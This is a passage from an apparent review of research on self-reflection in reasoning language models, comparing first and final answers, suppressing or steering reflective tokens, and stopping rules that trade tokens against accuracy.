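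Zichen Liu and colleagues disagreed in a 2025 blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They argued that such phrases occur in base models before any reinforcement learning, and often don't lead to a better answer. Results from earlier sections support the first claim. The Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues used verified and backtracked before training, and Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote an occasional "Wait". Training seems mostly to make an existing habit more frequent. Counting phrases can't show whether the habit improves answers.

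### From the first answer to the last

Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate answer in each trace with the final one. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. A language model found the candidate answers, and a program checked whether they were right.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, though the paper's detailed token counts give a slightly lower range of about 15% to 41%. It raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which gained the most.

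| Benchmark | First answer | Final answer | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 10,723 | 3,676 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 12,254 | 3,705 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 6,597 | 3,472 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 7,492 | 3,326 |
| Math500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,522 | 2,345 |

The 2% figure understates how much reflection helps. Suppose a model writes 100 traces with five candidate answers each. Every answer after the first counts as a reflection, so there are 400 reflections. The first answer is right in 80 traces, and the model corrects it in 4 of the other 20. Those 4 corrections are only 1% of the reflections, but they fix a fifth of the wrong first answers. On Math500, reflection cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 7.8% to 2.6%.

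However, some of the gain may not be real. If the extractor garbles a correct first answer, reflection appears to fix a mistake that the model never made. Averaged over the eight models, the gain was about 6 points on OlympiadBench and 4 on Math500, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024 and AMC. AIME answers are whole numbers, while OlympiadBench and Math500 also have fractions and formulas, which are easier to extract wrongly. People checked 426 of the extracted candidates and found about 6% faulty. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

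Because Qwen3-8B wrote 6.9 candidate answers per trace on Math500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024, Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easy problems. Reflection also made up a larger share of the trace on Math500, 48% compared with 26% on AIME 2024, but the model used fewer tokens for it.

*FoE* reports that later solutions do more harm than good. Among the AIME 2025 cases in which Qwen3-8B's first and later solutions were not both right, the later solutions turned a right answer wrong in 15.5% and a wrong answer right in 5.4%. About 94% of the wrong first solutions stayed wrong. However, Kang and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same benchmark. The two studies may measure different things, since a model can try a bad alternative and still end on its first answer.

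### What reflective training traces teach

Models improve when they train on traces full of reflection, even though reflection changes few answers. To study why, Kang and colleagues built six datasets by cutting the same correct traces at a different point for each, from the first candidate answer to the sixth. They trimmed each dataset to 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection contained half as many problems as the one with the least. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each dataset.

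Models trained on the most reflective traces from Qwen3-8B were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective traces. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, while an additional 5,636 tokens of reflection per response contributed only 0.3 points. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, reflection accounted for a larger share of the gain, contributing 1.15 points compared with 2.65 from the first answer.

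These traces may have had little correction in them to learn from, because the researchers had kept only those that repeated the right answer more than six times. Kang and colleagues addressed this in a further experiment with five datasets, in which the share of traces containing a wrong answer that the model went on to correct ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

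Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, raising the first-answer accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces help because they show a student model several routes to the same answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Changes of strategy

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for "aha moments" directly. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces along the way. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace contained a shift, meaning that the model explicitly dropped one strategy for another. It found shifts in 6.31% of traces.

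The smallest model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. Most of that gap comes from combining results from different tasks.

| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Math500 | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Rush Hour (sliding blocks) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About five in six of the shifted traces were attempts at Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics the gap was real but smaller, and it shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. Even this smaller gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly. On crosswords, the apparent advantage of shifts was not statistically significant when the researchers compared attempts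 at the same puzzle.

The experiment is also a weak test of what happened in R1-Zero. The smallest model improved only from 31% to 35% on Math500 over 950 training steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and improved far more. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did check DeepSeek-R1 itself, but they report its rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. R1's accuracy without a shift was only 54%, whereas Kang and colleagues got 98.4% on Math500 from a later version. Something about the set-up must have kept R1 from working normally.

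Prompting a model to reconsider worked better than relying on it to do so unprompted. When the researchers called the smallest model again with a cue to reconsider, its accuracy on Math500 rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. It gained 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour. Because this review happens in a separate call, the rates from the section on revision apply. The second pass corrected 23.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 22.8% of the right ones, so the break-even accuracy is about 50%. Most current models already score above that on Math500 and would lose accuracy at these rates. The method requires a second call for every question, and the researchers didn't compare it with a vote among independent answers.

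### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' measure does not count corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer, although these may be the most useful kind.

The best evidence on such early repairs comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open models, cut them at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and inserted a disturbance such as a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own trace eight times. On problems in mathematics, science and logic, most models nearly always reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar design and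 inserts arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6.

These repairs are probably easier than those a model has to make in practice. All nine models had already solved every problem in the test, and another model wrote the incorrect steps, which may have made them easier to detect. A model's own mistake on a problem near the limit of its ability is likely to be harder for it to detect.

*FoE* comes closer to that case. The researchers told Qwen3-8B about errors it had made early in its trace. While the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected 67.1% of them. In later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the faulty reasoning in 64.2% of cases, and didn't correct the error at all in 31.1%. Early correction also matters most in Wolf and colleagues' theory of search. A study that starts counting at the first answer could therefore miss much of what reflection contributes.

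There is some evidence that models' passing remarks about their own steps help indicate whether those steps are correct. *ReasoningFlow* examined three reasoning models on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Steps that the models later approved were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they were unsure about and 45.6% for steps they criticised. The judgements are still far from reliable, since nearly half of the criticised steps were right.

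Results from mathematics may not carry over to other tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models still answered correctly after an error in their reasoning. Reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, such as visual puzzles, but less often than ordinary ones on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark.

These results may also be out of date, because all eight models in Kang and colleagues' study are from 2025. Models have at least become much better at locating errors since the older tests. On the traces that Tyen and colleagues collected, GPT-4 located 17% to 62% of the mistakes, depending on the task, and von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 located 64% to 92%.

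### Taking reflection out

Researchers can compare first and final answers to see what changed after the first answer, but to learn what would have happened without any reflection, they have to remove it.

#### Blocking words

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that the word that opens a check tends to have a lower probability when the check merely confirms something. So they blocked "wait" whenever its probability was below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3, for example, would block a "wait" with a probability of 0.2 but allow one with a probability of 0.8.

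On four mathematics benchmarks, this shortened the responses of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The researchers picked a different threshold for each model, apparently after seeing the results. With a shared threshold of 0.9, every model lost a small amount of accuracy, between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* blocked a much longer list of words, including "hmm", "maybe", "I" and "we", in two small distilled models. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of varied reasoning tasks but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The smaller model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on AIME 2024.

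The token limit makes the improvements hard to interpret. The study capped responses at 4,096 tokens, but Liu, Shen and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote almost 13,800 tokens on average for an AIME 2024 problem under a higher limit. Its accuracy was 50.8% with the higher limit and 21.6% with the cap. Blocking words may therefore have helped on long problems just by letting more responses finish.

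When a word was blocked, the larger model continued to check and revise its work in other words, such as "There must be a mistake in my understanding", so blocking a word removes only the reflection that depends on it.

#### Steering the model's internal state

Activation steering changes the vectors inside the model instead of its words. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, averaged these vectors over reflective passages and subtracted the average over other passages. This gives a direction associated with reflection. They then removed the part of it that lay along the average of all reasoning text, since weakening that part might damage reasoning in general. While the model writes, the method replaces its internal state $h$ at selected layers with

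$$h' = h - (1-\alpha)\, d\,(d^\top h)$$

where $d$ is the direction, with length 1, and $d^\top h$ is the amount of it in the current state. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the model keeps 70% of that component and everything else stays the same.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this setting reduced reasoning tokens by 21.8% and accuracy by 0.1 points on Math500, and by 21.0% and 1.5 points on GPQA. When Hu and colleagues reran the method from *ReflCtrl*, it saved fewer tokens on both benchmarks (13.9% and 17.7%) and lowered accuracy by at least as much. Their own method saved only 6.6% and 9.6% on the smaller Qwen3-8B, so its savings depend heavily on the model.

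They had chosen the value 0.7 after looking at these results, so they also ran a test on 500 new problems with all settings fixed in advance. The saving held up, at 21.0%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss greater than their limit of one point.

Steering affects other reasoning as well as reflection. In two small models, the *ReflCtrl* method cut tokens in reflective steps by 75% to 85% and in other steps by 34% to 44%. When Hu and colleagues skipped the step that protects general reasoning, the saving on GPQA doubled to 43.4%, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points. A small loss of accuracy under steering could therefore come from lost checks or from damage to forward reasoning.

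#### Rewriting and resampling

Von Recum and colleagues got a less favourable result from removing doubt. They had another model paraphrase the start of a trace without changing its content. The paraphrase left out most of the hesitation, and the original model then continued in the same assured style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from its usual 15.3% to 7.6%. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disturbance, including false facts.

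This fits the other results fairly well, despite an apparent conflict. Blocking an unlikely "wait" removes checks that the model was hardly inclined to make, and the model can still express the remaining checks in other words. A confident paraphrase discourages all checking. Suppressing all reflection harms performance, but cutting only the least certain reflection seems to do little harm.

Adding doubt helps more after some disturbances than others. On the logic problems, writing "Wait" straight after the disturbance raised the recovery rate by up to 20.5 points when the inserted text was the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step. "Wait" may remind the model to return to the question, but it doesn't identify the error.

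A finer test replaces a single sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) and *Thought Branches* (2025) have the model rewrite a trace many times from sentence $S_i$ onwards, keep the versions in which the new sentence means something different, and compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $p(A_{S_i})$ is the distribution of final answers with the original sentence, and $p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ is the distribution when a different sentence $T_i$ takes its place. Suppose that 95% of continuations reach 408 and 5% reach 398 when the check in line 4 is present, and that the shares are 80% and 20% without it. The importance of the check is then

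$$0.80 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.95} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.05} \approx 0.14 \text{ nats}$$

Measuring a check's value by removing it can give too low an estimate, because the model may write the same check a few lines later. *Thought Anchors* found that the model usually replaced a sentence expressing uncertainty with another of the same kind. *Thought Branches* therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep the content from reappearing, and measures importance only in traces where it never does. The same problem affects every study that blocks a word or deletes a sentence, because a small effect may mean either that the check was useless or that the model made it anyway.

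### Deciding where to stop

A user can also let the model reflect normally and end the trace once further reflection is unlikely to help. Kang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-8B with two small helper models. One predicts from the question whether reflection is likely to correct anything. The other detects candidate answers as the main model writes the trace. Depending on the prediction, their program stops the trace at the first candidate or at the third.

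The milder stopping rule saved 24.5% of tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, from 84.7% to 81.8%. That raised the share of wrong answers by nearly a fifth, so the 2.9-point drop may sound smaller than it is. Always stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, about as much as reflection had added.

Dividing the tokens saved per question by the share of answers lost gives an exchange rate. With the 24.5% saving, it is

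$$\frac{15{,}125 - 11{,}414}{0.029} \approx 128{,}000$$

tokens saved for each correct answer lost. Kang and colleagues also report a gentler setting, which saved 12.0% for one point, or about 180,000 tokens per lost answer, and a harsher one, which saved 40.7% for 8.1 points, or about 76,000. The first cuts are the best bargain. At an assumed price of two dollars per million tokens, 128,000 tokens cost 26 cents, so the standard setting makes sense only if a lost answer costs less than that.

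A developer can find a stopping point for another model in the same way:

1. Collect a few hundred full traces on questions with known answers, similar to those the model will face.
2. Mark the candidate answers in each trace, check which are right, and record how many tokens the model had used by then.
3. For each possible rule, such as stopping at the first, second or third candidate, calculate the accuracy and the average number of tokens.
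4. Work out the tokens saved per answer lost, and choose the rule that suits the cost of a mistake.
5. Test that rule on new questions by actually cutting the traces.

Step 3 can be done on saved traces because a model made to stop at a candidate answer nearly always gives that candidate as its final answer. Fewer than 0.5% of the traces that Kang and colleagues cut for training ended with a different answer. A model may also settle on its answer before writing it down. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), earlier studies found that forcing an answer partway through a trace often produced the same answer as the full trace, especially in larger models.

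*FoE* stops a trace when the model's answers agree. Every two steps, the program pauses the trace and asks for an answer with four different prompts, 12 times each. It stops the trace if at least 60% of the replies to each prompt agree and the most common answer is the same for all four. This needs no known answers or helper models, but it needs control over how the model generates text. The full method also steers the model away from likely errors in its first solution, so the results don't isolate the effect of stopping.

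The table compares the methods on Qwen3 models of different sizes.

| Method | Model and benchmark | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking unlikely "wait" tokens | Qwen3-32B, four mathematics sets | −8.4% | −0.6 |
| Activation steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Math500 | −21.8% | −0.1 |
| Activation steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPQA | −21.0% | −1.5 |
| Stopping at the first or third candidate | Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | −24.5% | −2.9 |
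| Stopping on agreement, with error steering | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | −50.3% | +2.2 |

The 2.2-point gain in the last row is only two more correct answers out of 90, because AIME has 30 problems and the researchers ran each three times. That gain could be chance, but the saving in tokens is much too large to be. *FoE* reports that the probes and steering add 4.6% to the running time when the program never stops early.

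### The same tokens spent another way

Even when reflection improves accuracy, another method might improve it more with the same compute. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its system samples 32 traces per problem, and when the model's confidence drops during a trace, it can discard the trace, regenerate from one sentence back, or insert a prompt to reflect.

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted traces that end correctly | Total tokens |
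|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the trace | 73.3% | – | 15.6 million |
| Go back one sentence | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 million |
| Reflect | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 million |

Reflection rescued nearly twice as many traces as a restart, which is good evidence that it did more than give the model another try. The difference in final accuracy is less certain, because these percentages correspond to 22, 23 and 25 correct answers out of 30. Reflection also used 15% more tokens than discarding, and spending those tokens on additional traces might have closed part of the gap.

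Forward reasoning is harder to lengthen. A user can raise the overall budget but does not control how much of it the model uses before its first answer. In Kang and colleagues' training experiment, first answers became more accurate although the reasoning before them did not get longer, so the improvement came from better forward reasoning.

The tokens used after the first answer could instead go toward generating more samples. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B used 7,918 tokens up to its first answer and 3,305 after it, so 12 full traces use about as many tokens as 17 that stop at the first answer. It isn't obvious which set would do better in a majority vote, because the shorter traces provide five more votes but are right 81.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for full traces.

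The calculation is clearer when a program can recognise a correct answer, as with code that has good tests. One success is then enough. If a single truncated trace solves a hard problem 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 17 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{17} \approx 83\%$$

To match this with 12 full traces, reflection would have to raise the success rate of each from 10% to about 14%. On AIME 2024, reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 82.1%, and full traces took about a third more compute than truncated ones.
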